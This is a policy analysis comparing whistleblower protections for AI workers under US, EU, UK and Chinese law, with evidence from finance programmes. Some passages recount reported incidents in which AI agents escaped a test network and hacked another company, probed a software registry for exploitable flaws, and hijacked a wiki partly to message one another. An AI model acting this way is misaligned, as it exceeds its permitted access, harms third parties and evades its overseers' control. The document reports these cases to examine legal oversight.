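The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), is shorter and broader. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any business. It has no compute threshold, and its definition of AI includes most software that learns from data, with an exception for common products such as word processors. The bill could protect a hospital technician who works with a diagnostic model as well as a researcher at OpenAI.

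Workers could report two kinds of problem. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. This second category would protect someone who warned that a foreign government could copy a company's best model.

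The worker only has to reasonably believe that the problem is one of these. The bill would therefore protect a mistaken report if a sensible person with the same information could have made the same mistake. Luskin describes the test as good faith, but the bill's wording requires more than sincerity.

The bill would protect reports to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act. It would also protect helping an official investigation, but not posting on social media. It covers only "lawful" acts, so it might not help a worker who broke the law to get the evidence.

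A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, under the procedure that already applies to airline whistleblowers. Its burdens of proof are much like California's. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

A worker who won their case would get their job back with the same seniority, double their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Double pay is a much stronger deterrent than California's $10,000 penalty. A researcher on $500,000 a year who was out of work for two years would recover $2 million in back pay, before interest.

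Employees could not waive these rights by contract, and an employer could not insist on arbitration first. This would deal with part of the problem of exit agreements. The bill forbids retaliation in "post-employment" terms, so it should stop a company from cancelling a former employee's shares because they reported to a federal agency. But it would not stop the company from offering something in return for a promise never to criticise it in public.

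### Where the federal proposals stand

Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with Chris Coons and four other senators, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons filed nearly identical text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass.

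Filing an amendment doesn't put it in the bill, however. Their amendment is number 6115, and the Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists dozens with slightly lower numbers as "ordered to lie on the table", which means that senators had submitted them but the Senate had not taken them up.

On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text it had negotiated with the House, but its announcement lists no provisions, and the amendment's inclusion is unconfirmed. The committee said the text came from its own bill, reported on 16 June, and the bill the House passed in July. The amendment's number suggests that the senators filed it after the committee had finished its bill, so it could have reached the final text only if negotiators added it or the House bill had something similar. Its subject would not have ruled it out, since the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael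 D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains a water projects act and a forestry act. Congress still had to pass the negotiated bill.

The third proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. They published it for comment before introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues report that it includes whistleblower protections but rate the Grassley bill as the strongest federal proposal.

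The draft could also weaken state protections. For three years, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Its whistleblower clauses might survive because they regulate how employers treat staff, but they apply only to frontier developers, and a court could treat them as part of SB 53's regulation of AI development. New York's labour law is safer because it applies to employers generally.

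Employees in California could lose protection even if the whistleblower clauses survived. If federal law displaced the duty to follow a published safety framework, breaking that framework would no longer violate state law, and employees outside the safety team would have less to report. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. States would be giving up working protections for federal ones that Congress has not finished writing, though there is a reasonable case for one national rule.

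On 23 July House members introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. A month later Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for a committee session in September to amend the bill, and for new language on containing AI models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). His request followed the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, which is also a good test case for the whistleblower laws.

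### Would the law protect a warning before an escape?

OpenAI's model escaped its test network through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose an engineer had noticed weeks earlier that the network was not properly sealed, and had told her manager that the model might get out and attack other companies. He said the test would go ahead, and she told a government agency. At that point, nobody had been harmed, and no specific law required the network to be sealed.

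Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing federal law protects the whistleblower at all. In California, her best argument might rest on OpenAI's published framework. If the framework promised a secure test environment and the company knowingly used an insecure one, she could report a violation of SB 53 without being a covered employee.

If the company broke no promise, she has to rely on SB 53's danger provision. A model that escapes and hacks other companies clearly poses the right kind of risk, since it evades control and carries out a cyberattack. The scale of the harm is harder to establish, because a break-in at one or two companies is unlikely to cost $1 billion. She would have to reasonably believe that the model could do much worse. That is plausible for a model that finds flaws nobody knew about, but a company lawyer would have many grounds to dispute it. She also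 has to be a covered employee, which probably includes someone responsible for the test's safety but may not include a network engineer who happened to see the open connection.

In New York, a whistleblower would need to show a danger to public health or safety, but not a billion dollars in damage. An attack on a hospital would meet that requirement more easily than an attack on a software company.

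The Senate bill fits her case best. It covers danger to national security as well as public safety, sets no minimum damage, and does not depend on her job. But it protects reports of a *failure to respond* to a danger, and when she first speaks to her manager, he has not yet had a chance to respond. She could argue that preparing to run the test on an unsealed network was already a failure, and that argument is stronger once he refuses to fix it. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself. The bill's provision on security vulnerabilities helps her less than its name suggests, because it concerns people acquiring the technology, not a model getting out.

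| Law or proposal | Status | The engineer, as an employee | The same warning from a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing federal law | In force | Unclear | Unclear |
| California's general law | In force | Only if she reasonably believes the company broke a law, such as the duty to follow its published framework | No |
| SB 53's danger provision | In force | Only if safety incidents are part of her job and she reasonably fears more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | No |
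| New York's labour law | In force | Probably, if the escape would endanger public health or safety | Same as an employee |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company is failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Same as an employee |
| Grassley–Coons amendment | Filed; inclusion in the negotiated defence bill unconfirmed | Nearly identical to the Act | Same as an employee |
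| Great American AI Act | Draft | Depends on the final wording | Depends on the final wording |

None of the laws in force expressly protects a whistleblower who goes to a newspaper. A federal containment rule like the one Subramanyam wants could simplify her position. If the law required companies to seal their test environments, an open connection would itself be a violation, and she would not have to estimate the damage.

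### What advocates still want

Luskin wants the Senate bill to cover companies that break their own safety rules. Her example is OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024, which employees described to the press. California already covers such violations by large developers by making their published frameworks binding, but this leaves out rules that a company never publishes. Luskin also notes that the Senate bill offers no monetary awards like those some agencies pay to financial whistleblowers.

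The lack of protection for public disclosure is a larger gap. Both SB 53 and the Senate bill depend on an official acting on a report, and LawAI doubts that officials in California can. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change course, and no federal agency has established authority over these risks. The engineer in the example could report correctly and keep her job, and the test could still go ahead. LawAI therefore recommends, as an immediate step, that California's agencies hire or consult people who understand AI. The attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of whistleblower reports every year from January 2027, which should give some idea of whether anyone is using the law.

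Advocates also worry that companies can pressure employees without firing them. San Francisco Public Press points out that SB 53 doesn't address companies taking back equity. The act's ban on contracts that prevent protected reports may still cover some contract terms that allow this. LawAI adds that the act doesn't protect employees from retaliation for a spouse's report, and that spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

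### Objections to broader protection

Companies' main objection is that protecting more whistleblowers would lead to more leaks of secrets. California guards against this by exempting whistleblower reports from its public records law and requiring officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before sharing a report. The Senate bill would protect a report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, but it has no comparable safeguard and no rules on how their offices must handle a dangerous test result. Adding a secure channel for sensitive material would answer the objection without reducing the number of people who can report.

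Some reports will also be wrong. Specialists disagree about what a model can do, and a false alarm could delay a product or take up the time of the few officials who understand the subject. California dealt with this by restricting its danger provision to people with safety responsibilities, and LawAI accepts that their reports are likely to be better informed. But the person who notices a problem, such as an open network connection, may be a contractor or a junior engineer in another department. A report also only starts an inquiry, which officials can drop if the evidence is bad. The reasonable-belief test is a better way to screen reports because it is based on what the person knew.

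The hardest objection to answer is that an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a danger first, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Double back pay gives employees a reason to try this. Ryan Beiermeister's disputed dismissal from OpenAI shows how difficult these cases can be. SB 53's danger provision would probably not have covered her objections to ChatGPT's adult mode, because they did not concern mass casualties. The Senate bill might have covered them if she reasonably believed that the company was ignoring a specific danger to children.

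A company with poor records could lose a case it deserved to win. That is a real drawback, but airlines have worked under the same burdens of proof since 2000. An employer can protect itself by recording performance problems when they arise and by keeping any manager the report criticises out of decisions about the employee. Under SB 53, a temporary court order also does not prevent a company from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct. The company holds most of the evidence, and it would have little reason to produce it if the burden stayed entirely on the employee.

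## What protection do European, British and Chinese law give?

EU law covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and it makes retaliation easier to prove than American law does. But it protects only reports about breaches of EU law. British law also protects some warnings of danger when nobody has broken a rule. China rewards some reports about companies, but whistleblowers have little defence if officials treat the information as secret.

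### The EU Whistleblower Directive

A directive is an EU law that each member state must carry out through its own legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that national laws had to meet by December 2021 and may exceed.

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including current and former employees, job applicants, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It would protect a contractor who attacks models in safety tests, whom California's SB 53 does not cover. It also protects relatives and colleagues who could suffer retaliation at work, such as a whistleblower's partner who also works in AI.

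A report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the listed areas, such as product safety, nuclear safety, data protection or the security of computer networks. "Breach" includes conduct that complies with the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. For example, a company might split one training run into two on paper so that neither crosses a compute threshold. A breach that has not yet happened also counts if it is very likely. The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the Directive's scope, so a worker who makes an honest and sensible mistake is still protected.

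Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. An impartial person or department must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. A worker can also go straight to a national authority without telling the employer first, whereas in New York a worker is normally expected to raise the problem with a supervisor first. The authority must also acknowledge the report within seven days, and it has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

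The rule on public disclosure in OpenAI's European appendix comes from the Directive. It protects workers who go public if the authorities failed to act, or if the workers have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent or that reporting to the authorities would be risky or futile. A risk of irreversible damage can count as an imminent danger, which could matter for AI because many of the harms that AI workers fear are irreversible. But the danger must still arise from a breach.

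Under the European rule, a worker who goes to court over retaliation has to prove only that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it acted on "duly justified grounds". In California, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. The European rule would help someone in Ryan Beiermeister's position, if her objections counted as a report of a breach, because OpenAI would have to produce the evidence about its decision.

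The Directive also addresses several pressures that keep AI workers quiet. No contract, including an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute, can waive its protections. A worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing trade secrets. Industry-wide blacklisting counts as retaliation, although a rejected applicant would have trouble proving it. Member states must also penalise people who knowingly make false reports.

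National security is the main exception. The Directive leaves member states free to protect their essential security interests and does not change their rules on classified information. It also excludes reports about defence procurement unless another EU law covers them. An engineer who disclosed a dangerous flaw in a model could therefore lose protection if a government had classified the test results. As governments make more use of the most capable models, this exception could cover more of what engineers at AI companies know.

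### AI Act breaches since August 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI products and general-purpose models. Article 87, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The Directive has covered these reports since 2 August 2026.

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had opened a reporting channel about eight months earlier. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that confidentiality was the main safeguard in the meantime, because the Directive did not automatically cover these reports. Some were already protected because they also concerned product safety, privacy or information security.

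The channel is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or to certain other AI systems the office supervises. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. The office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether the matter is within its powers, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. If the employer identifies an anonymous reporter and retaliates, the Directive still applies.

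The Commission's page gives no figures for reports received or their outcomes. Until the Commission publishes some, outsiders cannot judge whether AI workers trust the channel.

Insiders are especially important here because most other people cannot use the office's general complaints form to report breaches of the main duties on general-purpose models. The form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, excludes Articles 53 to 55, which contain those duties. It also requires complainants to identify themselves. Only companies that build products on another firm's model have a separate route for such complaints.

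In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered this and that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before saying anything publicly. An employee who knew could have told the AI Office during those weeks.

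### Does a dangerous practice have to break a rule?

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects workers only if the conduct they report breaches EU law, or if they have reasonable grounds to think it does. How much this limits protection depends on how many dangerous practices the AI Act forbids.

The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". In May 2026 OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and independent researchers say the agents looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers'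 allegation.

Euractiv and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) both describe this as a failure to report as the Act requires, but a breach is not certain, because the Act is vague about how serious an incident has to be. Its definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If OpenAI's account is right, the RubyGems incident may not meet this definition.

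An OpenAI engineer who told the AI Office about the incident would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had a duty to report it, but she would not have to settle that question. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed, would support that belief because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. Timing could have been a bigger obstacle, because in May she would have had to argue that the matter also fell under an older category such as network security. From August she could rely on Article 87.

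Suppose instead that she shares Jacob Coxon's worry that AI companies are racing to build systems that nobody can control. The AI Act requires a provider to assess and reduce the serious risks of its own models, including loss of control. But it does not forbid a company to develop AI too fast in order to compete, or require it to stop because its rivals are careless. She would have no breach to report, so the Directive would not protect her, however well founded her fear. She would have a much stronger claim to protection if she could show that her employer had cut short a required risk assessment to release a model sooner.

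Sources disagree on whether the Act's duties apply to models that a company has not released. The Commission told Soares that they apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that there was no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation centred on when something enters the market. The Next Web reports that the duties on the most capable models begin once a model is on the market. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for hacking Hugging Face was an internal one that it never released.

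OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents. The Act's amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. That exemption seems a poor fit for a company that uses its research models to build commercial products, but an employer could still invoke it.

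Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the Directive for AI workers, consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. Koivula works at the Future of Life Institute and Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, so both want strong protection and have no obvious reason to understate what the Directive covers. The engineer who noticed an unsealed test network before OpenAI's agents escaped could not be sure that the Directive would protect her if she worked in Europe.

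Her case may be better than their caution suggests. She could cite the Commission's statement about the whole lifecycle as reasonable grounds for believing that the Act applied. She could also argue that keeping a dangerous model in-house to avoid the rules defeats their purpose, which the Directive treats as a breach. But no court is known to have ruled on either argument, so she would risk her job by relying on them.

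### National differences within the EU

In practice, a European worker's rights depend on national law. Every member state had adopted a whistleblower law by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch, but the Commission had not yet confirmed that these laws fully met the Directive's standards. Some countries adopted their laws very late, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for missing the deadline.

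A 2024 Commission report found that several states needed to improve the range of breaches they covered and their measures against retaliation. Some national authorities don't accept anonymous reports, and many states allow public disclosure only as a last resort. This comparison relies mainly on Koivula and Koch's guide, which doesn't rank the countries. The guide predates August 2026, so it can't be used to tell which states have since updated their laws for the AI Act.

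Such delays matter because a directive normally binds private employers only through national law. A worker could argue that Article 87 applies directly because it is part of an EU regulation, but the protections it refers to are in the Directive. Koivula and Koch therefore expect the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which can pass the case to Brussels. The Directive does expressly give people who report to an EU body the same protection as those who report to a national one, but someone dismissed for using the AI Office's channel would still have to bring the claim in a national court.

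Ireland is important because several American AI companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not named a regulator to receive reports about AI, though workers could go to the general Protected Disclosures Commissioner. The Protected Disclosures Act 2014 covers danger to any individual's health or safety, so a worker in Dublin may not need to identify a breach of the AI Act.

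### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

Britain protects whistleblowers through the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which applies to Google DeepMind's staff in London. Most of its categories of protected disclosure concern crimes and breaches of legal duties, but one covers information that tends to show that the health or safety of any individual "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show this and that disclosing it is in the public interest. On this point, the Act is broader than SB 53 and the EU Directive because it requires neither a minimum number of casualties nor a broken rule.

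The Court of Appeal narrowed British whistleblower protection in *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), which held that a disclosure needs enough specific facts to show the problem. An account of an open connection in a test network could meet that standard, but a statement that AI "could kill us all" probably could not.

In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely", in the category on legal duties, to mean more probable than not. If the word has the same meaning in the category on danger, the law could exclude low-probability catastrophes. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade would not make those deaths "likely". A worker could argue that the Act's test is whether people are likely to be *endangered*, and that a 10% chance of death is a danger. That seems the better reading, but there is no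 leading case on AI.

A worker can report to the employer or to a "prescribed person", a person or body on a list that ministers maintain. A report to a prescribed person is protected only if the worker also reasonably believes that the information is substantially true and within the recipient's remit. In 2025 the list included the Information Commissioner for data protection, Ofcom for online safety, and members of Parliament. It had no entry for AI and did not include the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests models. The closest fit for reports about a dangerous model may be the Health and Safety Executive, whose entry covers risks to the public from people's work, but its expertise is mainly in workplace safety.

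Ministers could add the AI Security Institute to the list by order, without a new Act of Parliament. This would be an improvement because the institute's staff could understand a technical report better than almost any other officials. But as of 2025 it had no statutory power to demand documents or stop a test, so it would have had to rely on the company's cooperation or on another regulator.

The Act also protects some disclosures to the press, on stricter conditions. The worker must not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. Usually the worker must also have reported the problem already, or have reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. A contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure is void. A disclosure loses protection if making it is a crime, as it can be under the Official Secrets Act. Staff of the intelligence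 agencies are not protected.

British law doesn't cap compensation, and a dismissed worker has seven days to ask a tribunal for an order continuing their pay until the hearing. But the worker wins a dismissal claim only if the report was the main reason for the dismissal. That is harder to prove than the American "contributing factor", and Britain left the EU before the deadline to adopt the Directive's presumption of retaliation.

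Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list of wrongdoing that workers can report, but included nothing specific to AI. Susan Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, has repeatedly introduced bills to create an Office of the Whistleblower that would set standards and support people who report wrongdoing, but none had become law by the end of 2025. Such an office could tell an AI engineer which regulator to approach, which is not obvious from the current list of regulators.

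### China's reporting channels and secrecy laws

China encourages people to report companies to the state. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a system of "whistleblowers" and internal informants, with large rewards and strict protection for those who expose serious violations or major hidden risks. In 2021 the market regulator and the finance ministry issued rules offering up to one million yuan (about $140,000) per case for reports of serious violations in areas such as food, medicines and the safety of industrial products. The rules do not name AI safety as one of these areas.

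China's Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers network security and requires the authorities to keep the reporter's identity confidential. An engineer who found a test network that was not sealed off could plausibly rely on this. The Work Safety Law forbids employers to dismiss workers or cut their pay for reporting safety problems at work, but it was written for places like mines and factories and is poorly suited to reports about a model that endangers people outside the company.

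China's 2023 rules on generative AI let users report services that break the law. The rules do not apply to systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they exclude the same internal models that cause difficulty in Europe.

Secrecy law is the most serious obstacle. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. Its categories are broad, and officials decide what falls within them. A worker may be unable to tell, before disclosing a test result, whether it is a company secret or a state secret. Under the Criminal Law, giving state secrets to anyone abroad normally carries five to ten years in prison. Especially serious cases carry ten years to life, and a court can impose the death penalty if the harm to the state is particularly grave. A worker therefore depends almost entirely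 on domestic authorities, which may be promoting the company as a national champion.

In an ordinary employment dispute, a Chinese worker is in some ways better protected than an American one. The Labour Contract Law requires employers to have a legal ground for dismissal, and workers can challenge a dismissal before an arbitration panel and then in court. These protections are less reliable in politically sensitive cases. China's constitution protects judges from interference by government departments and individuals, but the Communist Party supervises the courts. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then the country's top judge, publicly rejected judicial independence as a false Western ideal.

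Officials who receive a complaint may also have reasons to suppress it. The legal scholar Carl Minzner found, in a 2006 article on China's *xinfang* (petition) system, that superiors judged local officials partly by the petitions coming from their area. Those officials therefore had a reason to stop petitioners as well as to solve the problem. The study is old and does not concern technology companies, but a city government that depends on a large AI employer could have a similar incentive.

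There is no well-documented public case of a Chinese AI worker reporting a dangerous model to the authorities. This could mean that few people try, that officials handle reports quietly, or that the press cannot cover them. The best-known warning from another field came from Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan who told colleagues about a new respiratory illness in December 2019. Police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. After he died of Covid-19, a national investigation found the reprimand improper and the police withdrew it.

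## What have whistleblower laws achieved in other industries?

American whistleblower laws in finance, nuclear power, aviation and shipping have exposed frauds and dangers that inspectors and auditors missed. The laws have protected insiders' careers less well. Few employees who complain of retaliation win a ruling, and some cases last more than a decade. Programmes that pay for information have a better record, but they depend on an agency that can collect a large penalty and give the whistleblower a share.

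### Retaliation claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals destroyed the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, had warned the chairman in writing months before the collapse. But she had little legal protection, and Enron's outside lawyers advised that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues cite the act as a law that came only after a catastrophe, when nobody had spoken up, which is not quite accurate given Watkins's warning.

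The act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, certain other frauds or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor, Congress or a federal agency. An employee who suffers retaliation complains to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a Labor Department agency that mainly enforces workplace safety rules. As under California's SB 53, the employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the company then has a much heavier burden of proof.

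This test favours employees in principle, but they rarely won in the early years. Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* analysed more than 700 case files from the act's first three years. OSHA found for the employee in 13 of the 361 cases it resolved (3.6%), and 6.5% of appeals to the department's judges succeeded.

Many employees lost before anyone examined the employer's motive. Fulcrum (2008) quotes Moberly's testimony to a House subcommittee that over 95% of the cases before judges failed at least one legal threshold. The law might not have covered the type of misconduct or company, or the employee might have missed the 90-day deadline. California's SB 53 has similar thresholds. Its danger provision covers only employees in certain jobs who report a large enough risk to certain recipients.

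When OSHA did reach the question of motive, employers won almost 90% of the time, Compliance Week reports. Moberly concluded that the agency was misapplying the burden of proof. Some of the claims may have been weak, but there is also independent evidence that OSHA investigated poorly. Johnson's *‘We haven’t done a good job’* reports that the Labor Department's inspector general examined OSHA's 2009 investigations under three laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley. An estimated 80% missed at least one of the criteria for a proper investigation.

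The success rate is higher if settlements count as wins. The Center for Public Integrity's *Federal Bureaucracy Dismisses Most Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Claims* counts 1,066 dismissals, 230 settlements and 25 findings in the employee's favour, so employees won 2% of these cases outright, or 19% with settlements. Across all the whistleblower laws that OSHA enforced in 2007, the GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, put favourable outcomes at 19% to 21%, nearly all of them settlements. A settlement can be a good result, but it can also mean a small payment and no return to the job.

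Even a strong case can take years. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at UBS, said the bank fired him in 2012 for complaining about pressure to skew his reports. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not required the jury to find retaliatory intent. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that whistleblowers do not have to prove such intent under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The appeals court then ordered a new trial on different grounds, 13 years after Murray lost his job.

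The Supreme Court's ruling should help AI workers if Congress passes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which uses much the same test. The bill would send complaints to the Labor Department, whose capacity to handle them is uncertain. JD Supra describes a proposal for fiscal 2027 that would cut OSHA's whistleblower staff by about a third and limit the agency to claims under its own workplace safety act. The right the bill gives workers to go to federal court after 180 days would therefore be valuable to anyone who could afford a lawyer.

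### Awards under the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added financial rewards to the protections whistleblowers already had. Anyone who voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of what the agency collects. Whistleblowers who hire a lawyer can remain anonymous until the SEC is ready to pay them.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how officials set the award percentage. They can raise it if the whistleblower provides significant information, continues to help or uses the company's own reporting channel. They can lower it if the whistleblower took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it, which discourages insiders from letting a fraud grow to earn a larger award. The SEC cut eight awards for delay that fiscal year and four for the whistleblower's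 involvement.

By September 2024 the SEC had awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion. The annual totals have since fallen and then partly recovered. The table's figures for fiscal 2023 to 2025 come from *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026), and those for 2026 come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). Each fiscal year ends on 30 September.

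| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Individual awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

Payments are very unequal, which the averages do not show. Wang found that by August 2026, three people had received nearly 90% of the money awarded so far that year, while 14 had each received less than $500,000. Someone considering a report cannot count on an award of millions like those reported in the news.

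Most tips to the SEC earn no award. The agency received about 27,000 in fiscal 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. Without those two people's tips, the total was about 15,000, up from the 11,000 that Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* gives for each of the two previous years on the same basis. The SEC denied awards to 275 people in 2025. Between April and July it issued 31 denial orders in a row, the longest such run in the programme's history, according to Mondaq's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Slow Amid Record Denials and Heightened Scrutiny* (2025).

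Payment is also slow, because the agency must win its case and collect the money first. In fiscal 2025, the SEC granted an award to a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions and saved investigators a great deal of time, but it made no payment at the time because it had not yet collected anything. Future awards may shrink too. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, compared with $8.2 billion in 2024, although a single case accounted for more than half of the 2024 total.

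Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, argues that the programme has in effect left private lawyers to sift tips. News From The States' *Kansas professor urges greater federal transparency, oversight of corporate whistleblower programs* reports that he found about 25% of award money went to clients of lawyers who used to work at the SEC. Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy site, replies that records released by the agency identify the lawyers in all but three successful cases. Those records are better evidence against secrecy than against favouritism. Former SEC lawyers may simply choose stronger cases and present them well, but an insider without such a lawyer is still at a disadvantage.

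### Do awards expose more wrongdoing?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales investigated who first brings corporate fraud to light in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009). They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed cases that judges had dismissed, those that had settled for less than $3 million, and several other groups. For each of the remaining 216 alleged frauds, they searched about 800 news articles to find the person or organisation that first exposed it.

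Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 13% each for the media and industry regulators, 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. The method credits the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Watkins, with exposing Enron, and it could miss an employee who secretly tipped off a reporter. The figures also cover only frauds that were discovered.

The best evidence for awards in this study comes from healthcare. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue over fraud against the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Because the government pays for so much American healthcare, healthcare employees have a better chance of an award. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for other features of the industries. The researchers found no evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley's protection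 for employees had any effect, but their data covered only about the first two years of that protection.

Of the employees whom the researchers could name, 82% said their employer had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) point out in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that this often-quoted figure is based on just 17 people.

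Dey and colleagues used a much larger sample of more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits. Three appeals-court decisions had increased whistleblowers' potential rewards in some parts of the country, at different times, so the researchers could compare courts there with courts elsewhere. Larger rewards produced 6.9% more lawsuits. The extra claims do not seem to have been mostly worthless, because officials investigated for 36.5% longer, whereas they should have dropped worthless claims quickly. The share of cases that the government joined and the share that ended in settlement also each rose by about 3%. Employees did not become less likely to report inside the company first.

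These results weaken, but don't refute, the objection that paying whistleblowers mainly attracts bad claims. In an earlier version of the paper, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) noted that only 30% of the lawsuits settled, which raised the concern that many lacked merit. Companies have to respond even to claims that fail.

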